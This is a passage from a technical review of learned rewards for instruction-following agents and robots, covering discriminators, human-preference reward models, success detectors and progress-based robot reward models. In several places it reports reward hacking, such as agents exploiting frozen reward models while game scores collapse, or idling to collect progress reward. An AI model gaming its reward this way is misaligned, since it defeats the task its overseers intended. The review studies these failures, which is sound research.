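With video input, the Playroom discriminator could also rely on details unrelated to the task, a problem Żołna and colleagues had found with robot images. The group gives the example of a discriminator that memorises the exact shade of a patch of pixels in one human recording. The group used two safeguards against this.

One was image augmentation, in which a program cropped each image at random and applied two other changes, chosen from rotating, shifting and shearing, before the image reached the discriminator. A person would still recognise a robot on a bed, but a given patch of pixels no longer appeared in the same place. These changes do not alter colours, which matters when the instruction is to fetch the red robot and not the white one.

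The other safeguard was a second task, called language matching. The discriminator's network also had to judge whether an image and an instruction came from the same human episode. If M is the probability it gives to a match, the loss is

L = −average[log M(image, own instruction) + log(1 − M(image, another episode's instruction))]

A solver told to lift a red robot usually ends up with something red in the middle of the view, so the network has to connect words with objects to do well on the matching task. The group weighted the matching loss 100 times as heavily as the discriminator's ordinary loss. As a result, matching largely determined which image features the network learned to extract.

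Language matching resembles the instruction swapping used in BabyAI, but here the swapped pairs came from human recordings and only shaped the network's features. The discriminator still treated everything the agent did as a negative example, so false negatives remained a risk. The group noticed that when the discriminator began to give low scores to human recordings it had not trained on, the resulting agent usually performed poorly.

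### Putting an object on the bed

The group first compared training methods on a simple task, in which the agent received a computer-generated instruction to put a particular object on the bed. The data were 40,498 successful human episodes. A program checked which object ended up on the bed, but only to measure performance.

An agent trained on the adversarial reward alone never improved on its random initialisation, even with augmentation and language matching. Cloning alone produced an agent that put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Adding the learned reward to cloning gave reasonable results.

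Cloning with auxiliary tasks did as well or slightly better without any reward. One task was language matching, this time in the policy's own network. The other was judging whether an object, such as a yellow duck, was in view, with the right answers taken from the simulator. Combining cloning, the auxiliary tasks and the learned reward worked best.

The group concluded that the adversarial reward was better at reshaping existing behaviour than at building it from nothing. A likely reason is that an untrained agent's video looks nothing like a person's, so the discriminator can soon score all of it near zero. The reward −log(1 − D) is then also near zero whatever the agent does, so it barely distinguishes one action from another. AGILE's agent did learn from scratch, but on a five-by-five grid, where random moves sometimes bring two blocks together, whereas random movements in the Playroom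 almost never carry the right toy to the bed. DeepMind (2022) later gave a similar reason for starting with imitation, writing that without it agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense".

### What each part of training added

For the full range of instructions, the agent practised with a copy of itself. One copy, the setter, received a prompt and wrote an instruction, and the other, the solver, tried to carry it out. Only the solver earned rewards, but both roles were still trained by cloning. At first the setter often asked for impossible things, such as lifting an object that wasn't there. To make practice more useful, the group also trained a version in which half the practice episodes recreated a recorded room and replayed the human setter's movements and words.

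Human raters then watched videos of each agent responding to recorded instructions that it had not trained on, and judged whether it had succeeded.

| Training | Success (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20.1 | |
| With auxiliary tasks | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| With the learned reward | 46.8 | 9.5 |
| With replayed human instructions | 57.0 | 10.2 |
| People | above 90 | |

The increase from 37.3% to 46.8% measures the combined effect of the learned reward and the practice it made possible, because both agents had the same demonstrations and auxiliary tasks. Replaying human instructions then gave the agent better instructions to practise on. This step could not have helped a purely cloned agent, which doesn't practise. With good instructions to practise on, the learned reward therefore added up to 19.7 points over cloning with auxiliary tasks. The best agent did about as well when people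 gave it instructions live, succeeding 59.0% of the time.

The scripted tests show where the learned reward helped. The table gives success rates before and after the group added it.

| Test | Cloning with auxiliary tasks (%) | With the learned reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 47 | 64 |
| Lift an object | 55 | 76 |
| Put one object near another | 19 | 32 |
| Name a colour | 43 | 47 |
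| Say whether an object exists | 69 | 61 |
| Count objects | 34 | 32 |

The reward clearly improved movement but not answers to questions. The discriminator's short window may explain this. A second of video can show that the solver is picking up the right toy, but checking whether "three" is the right number of balls would require information about the rest of the room.

Scores also rose with more human data, by roughly the same amount each time the dataset doubled. On the movement tests, the gains were larger for the agent with the learned reward than for the one without it.

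Hand-written rewards still influenced these results. The group trained each version of the agent twice, then used the scripted tests to choose between the two runs and decide when to stop training. The learned reward replaced a programmed one during training, but someone without scripted tests would have needed human raters to make these choices.

### Changing the colour in an instruction

A discriminator that only recognised human-looking movement could raise success rates somewhat without understanding the instruction. To check for this, the group took an episode in which the setter had asked for a white robot on the bed and the solver had put one there. The discriminator gave high rewards around the moments when the solver found the robot and put it down. When the group changed "white" to "red" in the text and scored the same video again, the reward was low for most of the episode.

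In both versions, the solver earned a high reward at the start for standing still while it waited for its instruction. A waiting agent looks much like a waiting person, so the discriminator could not reliably distinguish the two.

The test shows that the reward depended on the colour word, since nothing else had changed. But it covers a single episode, and there was no red robot in the room. The discriminator could have detected the mismatch from the robot's colour alone, regardless of what the solver did with it. Language matching trains the network on this kind of mismatch. Changing "on the bed" to "under the bed" would have been a harder test, because all the right objects would still have been in view.

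### Worse predictions but better behaviour

The group also measured how well each agent predicted people's actions in recordings held out from training. The two agents trained with the learned reward predicted these actions worse than the purely cloned agents but did the tasks better.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team explains why an agent's accuracy at predicting human actions is a poor guide to its success. The usual measure, log probability, gives every action the same weight. People in the simulation spend much of their time doing nothing, and predicting that someone will stay idle counts as much as predicting that they will grasp an object.

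Suppose an episode consists of 500 routine steps and one decisive grasp. A cloned agent gives the human's action a probability of 0.995 at each routine step but only 0.1 at the grasp. A second agent gives it 0.99 at each routine step and 0.9 at the grasp. Compared with the first, the second agent loses about 2.5 in total log probability on the routine steps and gains about 2.2 on the grasp, so it scores worse overall even though it is nine times as likely to pick up the right object.

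The measure also tests the agent only in situations that people reached, so it misses what the agent learned by practising in others. People can complete the same instruction in many ways, so an agent that takes a different route to the toy gets a lower log probability without doing anything wrong.

### A success classifier trained on people

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the group also trained a classifier to predict them. It separates successes from failures, rather than people from agents as the discriminator does. The group trained it on human instruction-following episodes that raters had labelled. For each episode, the classifier received the instruction and 32 images spaced evenly from when the setter gave the instruction to the end of the episode. About 93% of the episodes were successes, so the group filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures.

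The group reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. Guessing, or calling every episode a success, gives 50%. The classifier reached 82.2% on new human episodes but only 62.5% on episodes from the best agent, so its advantage over guessing fell by more than half. Individual human raters averaged 90.2% across episodes from people and agents. Even the 62.5% benefited somewhat from agent data, because the group chose between versions of the classifier partly by their accuracy on two earlier agents.

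The drop is partly due to timing. People's episodes ended soon after they succeeded, so success almost always came near the end of the video. The agents' episodes ran for a fixed time, and success often came much earlier. The agents may also have failed in ways that people rarely do, and the training data contained few failures of any kind.

The classifier was much better at comparing agents than at judging single episodes. Across many versions of the agent, its predicted success rates followed the human ratings closely (R² = 0.92), with a slope near 1. That slope is surprising because a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 62.5% accepts successes only 25 percentage points more often than failures. If it made the same errors on every agent, a rise of 10 points in true success would raise its prediction by only 2.5 points. It must have accepted episodes more readily as the agents improved,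 probably because it responded partly to how competent the behaviour looked in general.

That is acceptable for ranking agents but risky in a reward, since an agent could raise its score by moving confidently towards the wrong object. The group hoped to train agents on such a classifier eventually, but did not do so in this work. The discriminator trains continually on the current agent's behaviour, so the videos it scores are not unfamiliar, but it has the opposite weakness of labelling the agent's successes as failures. A classifier trained on labelled episodes from both people and agents would avoid both problems, but would require more human rating.

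### The 2021 successor

DeepMind dropped the discriminator from its next agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent). According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), MIA's training consisted only of cloning and language matching, with no learned reward and no practice. The team also dropped the task that relied on the simulator's knowledge of which objects were in view. The only reason the team gives for the new training method is simplicity, and it does not report that the discriminator had failed.

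MIA worked in a larger environment with several rooms and learned from 2.94 years of new human play. It also chose eight movements at a time instead of one, as the earlier agent had. The team found that this improved performance considerably but was not sure why. When people gave MIA instructions live, it succeeded more than 70% of the time, about three quarters of the human rate. This is higher than the earlier agent's 59.0%, but the environment, the data and the network had all changed.

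The team did not compare MIA with the agents that had the learned reward, but the earlier results allow a rough estimate. When trained on the original Playroom data, MIA beat the earlier cloned agent with auxiliary tasks by 20% on average on the scripted tests. Averaged over the six tests, that cloned agent scored about 45%, the agent with the learned reward 52%, and the one that also had replayed instructions 57%. If the 20% is a relative improvement, MIA scored about 53%, roughly level with the first of the two learned-reward agents. If it means 20 percentage points, MIA scored about 65% and beat both.

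Either way, better cloning made up for at least much of what the discriminator had added. Nobody tested whether a discriminator would have improved MIA further. In the 2020 system, the discriminator had stood in for a person who watches and criticises the agent's work. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) describes MIA as a starting point that the team hoped to refine with feedback from real people. The team returned to a learned reward in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but fitted it to human judgements of the agent's behaviour.

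## Human judgements in place of demonstrations

The Playroom discriminator learned from recordings of people and treated everything the agent did as a failure. For the 2022 agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's team instead had people watch the agent at work and mark where it did well or badly, then trained a preference reward model on the marks. The agent worked in the Playhouse, the multi-room environment the team had built for MIA, and a setter again gave instructions to a solver.

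### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score R and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the scores are equal, the person is as likely to choose one option as the other. A lead of 1 makes the better option the choice 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 makes it the choice 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P for the choices people actually made.

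Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same exponential form, but its sum covers all possible trajectories, which is why LC-RL needed a map of each house. A comparison has only two options, so it doesn't need a map.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) applied the model to video games. An annotator compared two clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A clip's score was the sum of the reward model's outputs over its frames, so the reward model learned to score individual frames from choices between whole clips.

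### Comparing two moments of one episode

Two five-minute episodes in the Playhouse are harder to compare than two short clips of the same game because they take place in different rooms and involve different instructions and conversations. For example, it is hard to say whether an agent that fetched the wrong fruit did better than one that miscounted the chairs. The team considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting point, but long interactions soon diverge, and a robot's surroundings are hard to reset. Language models are easier to compare because they can answer the same prompt twice.

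The team therefore compared moments within a single episode. Raters browsed the video from the solver's viewpoint, adding a good mark when the solver completed the instruction or came closer to completing it, and a bad mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck earned a good mark and wandering into a different room earned a bad one.

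The reward model reads the episode up to a given moment and outputs a utility U. A good mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a bad mark as a preference for the earlier one. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the loss is

- −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if there are only good marks between them
- −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if there are only bad marks
- w (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are no marks, where w is a fixed weight.

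Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next) − U(now)

Suppose the agent picks up the orange duck, which earns a good mark, and then drops it in the kitchen, which earns a bad one. Three moments, one before the pick-up, one while the agent holds the duck and one after the drop, all start with a utility of zero. The first and second moments form a usable pair, as do the second and third, and each pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the utilities can be adjusted independently, one gradient step of size 1 raises the middle utility to 1 and lowers the other two to −0.5. Each loss falls to 0.20, and the agent would receive a reward of 1.5 for picking up the duck and −1.5 for dropping it.

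Marks of both kinds fall between the first and last moments, so the model has to learn from other episodes whether a duck on the kitchen floor is better or worse than an untouched duck. The squared term keeps the utility nearly flat where there are no marks, which concentrates the reward on the events that raters noticed.

Using the change in utility also affects how the agent behaves. In a long episode with discount factor γ, the return works out as

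(1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + γ²U₃ + …) − U₀

This is a weighted average of the utilities the agent reaches, minus the utility it started with. The agent does best by reaching a high utility quickly and staying there. As long as each drop lowers the utility, repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck earns less than picking it up once and holding it.

### What the judgements added to cloning

The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Some episodes showed an agent working for a person, and others showed two people. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent and took over when it was failing, so the recording contained both the mistake and the correction. The team also created extra negative examples by swapping instructions or the solver's replies between episodes.

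Training began with cloning alone, then combined cloning with reinforcement learning. On the scripted test of putting one object next to another, further cloning alone no longer helped, but adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The resulting agent also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters, both on the scripted tests and in human ratings of its behaviour. As with the 2020 discriminator, the gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

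The agent succeeded 89% of the time when people gave it instructions live. The paper reports this as 92% of the human rate in some places and 93% in others. The agent also finished tasks sooner than the cloned agent, as its reward encouraged it to.

The team then tested whether a second round of judgements would help, using only requests to build a tower. It collected and annotated 55,000 episodes from the cloned agent, trained a new agent on the resulting reward, and repeated the process with 66,000 episodes from the new agent. Each round improved performance, and raters scored the second agent higher than people on this task. The team ran only preliminary experiments with a similar approach on a question-answering task, naming objects.

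### An agent trained on scripted rewards

For comparison, the team trained another agent by reinforcement learning on the hand-written rewards for the six scripted tests. It did well on those tests but scored poorly in the human-rated evaluation, which used 162 situations from episodes in which people had tried to give an agent difficult instructions. The team presumed that it could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for.

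Faults in the scripted checks may also have contributed. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives examples from the same kind of test. A person might correctly call an object "blue", "light blue" or "cyan", so the programmer has to anticipate every acceptable answer. A lifting test needs a minimum height, which may make no sense if the object is a table. Correcting the counting test afterwards could change an agent's score by up to 30%.

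The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It shows that training on hand-written rewards for six kinds of request did not prepare the agent for open-ended ones. An agent with accurate hand-written rewards for thousands of requests might have done better, but learned rewards are meant to avoid the work of writing them.

### Success detectors trained on human labels

A simpler judgement is whether the agent succeeded. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, trained a model to make this judgement in three very different settings. They started from a three-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, which had already learned to connect images and language from a large, varied collection of both. They fine-tuned it on short video clips paired with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"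 and yes-or-no answers from people.

The first setting was the simulated household, with 546,887 labelled training episodes. The second was a robot arm inserting and removing gears of three sizes. In both, Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with detectors other teams had built specifically for that setting. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. For the gears, it shows the task on which the purpose-built detector lost the most accuracy when the scene changed.

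| Test | Purpose-built detector (%) | Fine-tuned Flamingo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Household, new episodes | 80.6 | 83.4 |
| Household, new agents | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Household, new agents and new tasks | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Inserting the large gear, usual camera | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Same task, different camera | 50.9 | 89.7 |
| Same task, extra objects in view | 71.8 | 90.6 |

Flamingo's advantage was greatest when the scene changed. Across the six gear tasks, it lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points with a different camera, while the purpose-built detectors lost between 11.5 and 48.3. But the test with the usual camera consisted mostly of training episodes, so some of these losses may reflect memorisation. With extra objects in view, the purpose-built detectors were still better at judging whether the robot had removed a gear.

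Flamingo had more trouble with new language. On household tasks with unfamiliar objects or actions, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, it scored 59.3%, which means it accepted successes only about 19 percentage points more often than failures. Human raters scored only about 88% because they sometimes disagreed with one another. The result was similar in the third setting, first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks such as washing dishes, where accuracy was 99% on the training videos but 62% on new ones.

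Du and colleagues used the detector to select successful demonstrations and trained policies by cloning them, rather than using it as a reward for reinforcement learning. On the large gear, policies succeeded 30% of the time when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the purpose-built detector did, so the difference in accuracy between the two detectors hardly mattered for this purpose.

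In 2023 Flamingo did no better than chance in the household without fine-tuning, but much stronger general-purpose models have since appeared. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by a small robot arm, using four frames from each. Chen's model, fine-tuned on about 52,600 robot episodes, reached 95.2% with more frames, but the difference is too small to establish that it was better. Fine-tuning helped on the familiar robot but not on robots and laboratories absent from the fine-tuning data, where the model scored 78.2%, compared with 79.4% before fine-tuning.

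Some researchers now use general-purpose models without further training. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses one to verify success while an agent learns from scratch. Other researchers continue to train specialised models. In *RoboReward* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model provided better rewards for training a real robot than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, although human rewards worked better than both.

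Judging the end of an attempt is easier than judging each step. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 evaluators on real robot videos and found that the best could select and filter whole attempts well, but none tracked setbacks reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol, when comparing pairs of images, had the best overall score for direction of progress, but it caught 36% of setbacks, and only about a third of those it reported were real. Evaluators were particularly poor at detecting when a robot had put an object in the wrong place, since the movement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. A reward based on changes in utility depends on catching such mistakes, and the Playhouse raters' bad marks provided direct examples of them.

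### What people have to provide

Demonstrations show success but don't include the agent's mistakes. A discriminator therefore gets its negative examples from the agent's behaviour, and training must avoid penalising the agent's successes. Human raters label each attempt on its merits, so they can credit an agent that succeeds in a way no demonstrator did, and nobody has to estimate the agent's success rate.

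Raters can also recognise a performance that is better than any they could produce themselves, which is how the tower-building agent could surpass people. Ibarz and colleagues' agents outperformed people at two Atari games, *Pong* and *Enduro*.

Using human judgements did not remove the need for large-scale human data, because people still have to watch the agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours. The Playhouse raters made about a thousand times as many marks, on roughly three and a half years of footage. They could skip through the videos, so the work took less time than that, but the footage was longer than the 2.94 years of human play collected to train MIA.

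The judgements also go out of date. The Playhouse team notes that its reward model is useful only for behaviour close to what raters have seen, so people have to judge new episodes as the agent changes. When Ibarz and colleagues instead trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs, the agents in three of the nine games learned to exploit the reward model, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. People who kept judging the agent during training could mark down such behaviour as it appeared.

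Raters also make mistakes. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' games, people tried to encourage promising behaviour instead of judging only the visible result, and the resulting reward kept the agent repeating useless actions. The Playhouse team asked its raters to mark progress, which creates a similar risk. The team warns that an agent may avoid a step that raters usually mark as bad even when a longer task requires it, such as taking a book off a shelf to make room for another.

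The two signals can't be compared fairly by setting the 2022 agent's 89% against the 59.0% that the best agent in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* achieved with people live, because the 2022 agent started from a better policy. MIA already succeeded more than 70% of the time without any learned reward, and the 2022 version of the cloned network was somewhat larger than the original MIA. The improvement over cloning within the 2022 experiments is better evidence that the judgements helped, although it includes the benefit of practice, which the cloned agent did not have. Nobody trained a discriminator starting from the same policy, so these results don't establish which kind of reward is better.

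The 2022 reward model, too, learned from demonstrations as well as judgements. It started from the weights of a cloned agent, kept learning to predict human actions, and was trained partly on marks on episodes between two people.

### Using both signals

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two signals deliberately. Their agent first learned to imitate human play, then improved by reinforcement learning on a preference reward model while still learning from the demonstrations. It beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They mattered most in games where random play almost never scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained only on preferences made no progress. (In most of these experiments, a program chose between clips according to the true game score, and this usually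 worked as well as or better than human annotators.)

Some versions also used demonstrations to train the reward model. A program paired clips from the demonstrations with clips from the agent's early play and always labelled the demonstration as better. This resembles GAIL. It helped in three games where exploration is difficult but hurt performance in *Breakout*, where the human players had not used the best strategy.

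Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, put both kinds of data into one formula. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a choice of that trajectory over everything the agent has done:

P(demonstration) = exp(R(demonstration)) / (exp(R(demonstration)) + Σ exp(R(agent's trajectory)))

With one agent trajectory in the sum, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It can also include rankings among the demonstrations. The table shows average final scores under the true reward on four simulated tasks, where higher is better. The version that combined preferences and demonstrations received half as many of each as the versions that used only one type of data.

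| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Ranked demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Both | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Combining demonstrations with preferences beat preferences alone on every task, but demonstrations alone did better than the combination on Lunar Lander and Ant. On the other two tasks, the combination's lead over demonstrations was small compared with the variation between runs. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would perform with human error.

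How the signals are combined made a bigger difference. The usual approach is to learn a reward from the demonstrations and then adjust it with preferences. On Half Cheetah, this scored at most 1,540, while LEOPARD, which uses both kinds of data throughout, scored 5,650. Brown and colleagues also got much lower scores from AILP, which trains one reward model with both a GAIL loss and a preference loss. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these two losses may conflict. If a rater prefers one of the agent's attempts, the preference loss raises that attempt's score, while the GAIL loss lowers it because the attempt came from the agent.

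LEOPARD only partly avoids this conflict because it ranks every demonstration above all of the agent's behaviour, even from late in training. Once the agent performs as well as the expert, that ranking is wrong about half the time. Ibarz and colleagues' automatic labels are wrong less often because they compare demonstrations only with clips from before reinforcement learning began, when the agent was usually worse than the expert.

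## Reward models from robot demonstrations

The Playhouse reward model learned to score progress from about five million marks by human raters. Few robotics groups could collect that many, but most have recordings of people steering a robot through a task. Much robotics work from 2025 and 2026 turns such recordings into step-by-step rewards by treating time as a measure of progress. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done. A network learns to predict this label from the instruction and the video so far. In the simplest scheme, the agent's reward at each step is the change in predicted progress, which is positive when the robot advances and negative when it undoes something.

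Researchers usually freeze the reward model before the agent starts practising, which avoids false negatives without AGILE's filter or positive-unlabelled learning. But successful demonstrations contain no examples of failure, and the frozen model has to score an agent that fails most of the time. Recent systems differ mainly in how they make up for this gap in the training data.

### When the expert pauses

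Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of progress, even within a successful demonstration. For example, an expert who takes ten seconds to put a cup on a plate might reach the cup at the third second, then hold still until the seventh while adjusting the controls.

| Second | What the expert does | Label t/T | Best prediction from a single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches for the cup | 0.1 | 0.1 |
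| 2 | Reaches for the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 7 | Holds still beside the cup | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Grasps the cup | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Carries it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | Puts it on the plate | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The label rises by 0.4 during the pause, when nothing happens, and by only 0.3 for grasping, carrying and placing the cup together.

This does more damage when the network receives the whole video than when it receives one image at a time. A network that receives single images cannot reproduce the labels, because the five frames from the third second to the seventh look the same. It minimizes the squared error on those frames by predicting their average label, 0.5. The resulting reward is sensible, with 0.3 for arriving at the cup, nothing for waiting and 0.3 for the grasp. Giving the network the whole video is useful for other reasons, but it lets the network fit the labels exactly by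 using the length of the wait. An agent that parks its gripper beside the cup would then earn 0.1 per second for four seconds.

Averaging over many demonstrations removes random pauses, but not those that most experts make at the same difficult moment, such as just before a grasp. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a survey, lists the assumption of steady progress among the field's main limitations. Real progress can jump when the robot completes a subgoal and stall while it searches or aligns a part, so a reward model has to distinguish slow but useful work from idling. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids time labels by spreading the reward for a success over the steps shortly before it, so an early pause gets no reward.

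### Pictures from before and after

An earlier system, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), scored changes rather than progress. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues asked online workers to describe what a robot had done in existing recordings (*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, 2021). The robot didn't need to be following an instruction or acting skilfully. If an arm moving at random pushed a drawer shut, the recording became an example of "close the drawer".

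LOReL's reward model is a classifier that takes the first image, the current image and a description, and estimates the probability that the change between the two images satisfies the description. Including the first image lets it handle instructions that refer to the starting situation, but it can't handle instructions about manner, such as "close the drawer slowly".

Some negative examples paired the images with a description from another recording, much as in BabyAI. The others kept the description but reversed the order of the images, so that a drawer that had closed now appeared to open. Reversal makes the classifier learn the direction of a change. But it fails for an instruction like "move the stapler", because moving the stapler back also satisfies the instruction, so the reversed pair is wrongly labeled negative.

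Nair and colleagues used the classifier for planning. A second network predicted the images that different sequences of actions would produce, and the robot carried out the sequence whose predicted result the classifier scored highest. On a real robot arm, the method succeeded 66% of the time across five tasks, such as opening the right-hand drawer.

### Playing demonstrations backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, extended reversal from pairs of images to whole videos. Their program stops a demonstration at a random frame i and plays the previous k frames backwards. In the example with the cup, stopping at the eighth second and rewinding three frames gives a video in which the robot seems to grasp the cup, let go and hover beside it. The labels rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The loss for a rewound video is

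L = Σ (R(frames 1 to t) − t/T)² + Σ (R(frames 1 to i, then t frames back) − (i − t)/T)²

where R is the predicted progress. The first sum runs over the i forward frames and the second over the k rewound ones. The reward model also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is zero throughout.

ReWiND's design includes a safeguard against measuring time instead of progress. Networks that process sequences usually receive a position code with each frame, and ReWiND's could have predicted t/T largely from that code, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues attached a code only to the first frame. When they added codes to all frames, predicted progress followed time more closely on demonstrations of new tasks (the rank correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85), but the model got worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71).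 Training without rewound videos lowered the second correlation further, to 0.56.

ReWiND needs few demonstrations of its own. It used five for each of 20 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The team added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection covering many robots, and used a language model to rephrase each Meta-World instruction in several ways. The trained reward model scored the demonstrations. A policy then learned from the scored data by reinforcement learning, before the robot began practising. For a new task, the robot received only an instruction and practised with the reward model's scores as its reward.

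During practice, ReWiND rewards the robot for its predicted progress at each step, rather than for the change in progress. This gives the robot an incentive to delay finishing. A robot that stays at a progress of 0.9 for 50 steps collects a reward of 45, while finishing the task ends the episode. ReWiND also gives a bonus for success, which has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from waiting. Zhang, Luo and colleagues justify the bonus as protection against noisy scores. The person who was resetting the scene anyway gave the bonus, though a success detector trained on human labels could do this instead. A fixed threshold on predicted progress would not have worked, because the range of scores differed between new tasks.

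After 100,000 steps of practice on eight new Meta-World tasks, ReWiND's policies succeeded 79% of the time. Policies trained with Video-Language Critic, an earlier model that learns to score later frames higher, succeeded 40% of the time. Policies trained on the success bonus alone almost never succeeded, so the progress scores account for most of the improvement. On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic, success rose from 8% to 10%. The tasks included folding a towel and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box.

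These results depend on a reasonable starting policy. The team chose the eight simulated tasks partly because the pre-trained policy already behaved sensibly on them. On the real robot, ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task.

### Comparing whole attempts

A rewound video shows a robot retracing the expert's steps, but real failures often look different. A robot may knock a cup off the table or pour beside the bowl. Laboratories have many recordings of such failures, but it isn't clear what percentage of progress to label them with, because a robot whose cup is on the floor isn't at any point in a successful demonstration.

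*Robometer* trains a reward model to judge which of two attempts is better, so the model can learn from failures that have no progress score. Its training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and many failures. Successful demonstrations get the usual progress labels, t/T for frame t of T, while failures without a score get none. Instead, a program pairs each failure with a successful attempt at the same instruction, and the model learns to pick the success. Other pairs compare a demonstration with a rewound version of itself or with a video of a different task. All videos are reduced to eight frames so that the model cannot judge quality by length.

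Robometer uses one vision-language model with four billion parameters to produce separate outputs for progress, success and preference. The agent's reward comes from the progress output. The comparisons used in training affect this reward only by changing the features that the outputs share, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model compares the rewards themselves.

Even so, they have a large effect. The table shows three versions tested on videos from new scenes. The videos cover six embodiments, including human hands, and three were absent from the training data. Time order is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. Attempt ranking is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order and 0 if the scores are unrelated to that order. The last column is the average gap between the final scores of successes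 and failures.

| Training | Time order | Attempt ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first version tracks progress through a successful video almost perfectly, but it gives failures nearly the same final score as successes, so an agent training on it would earn little extra reward for finishing the task.

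The main test on a real robot started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded at the chosen task 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning adjusted the random noise from which π0 generates its movements, leaving the policy unchanged. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, success rose to 85%. With RoboReward's rewards, it rose to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

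Robometer also determined when an attempt counted as a success, and a person only put the objects back. RoboReward served the same purpose in separate runs, but it often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each false positive rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt early.

### Remembering what has happened

In some tasks, the scene looks the same at different stages. If a robot has to fit a block onto its pegs four times in a row, the scene before the second fitting, when the task is 25% complete, looks like the scene before the fourth, when it is 75% complete. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model a grid of earlier images from the current attempt so that it can distinguish these stages.

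Edited demonstrations also change what a reward model learns about failure. An image-editing program alters successful recordings in two ways. Some edits leave the task valid, such as a new background or an extra object on the table. Others make it invalid, such as an empty gripper or the wrong object in the robot's hand. In a T-frame recording numbered from zero, frame i normally has the progress label g = i/(T − 1). A valid edit keeps this label, and an invalid one changes it to −g, so the labels penalize changes that make the attempt wrong but not unfamiliar scenes. Halfway through a task with a cup, for example, a frame showing the cup against unfamiliar wallpaper is still labeled 0.5, while one showing a bowl in the cup's place is labeled −0.5.

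Under this rule, a late mistake scores lower than an early one. If a robot carries the wrong object to the plate, its score falls from slightly below zero to nearly −1, and the robot loses reward at every step until it corrects the mistake.

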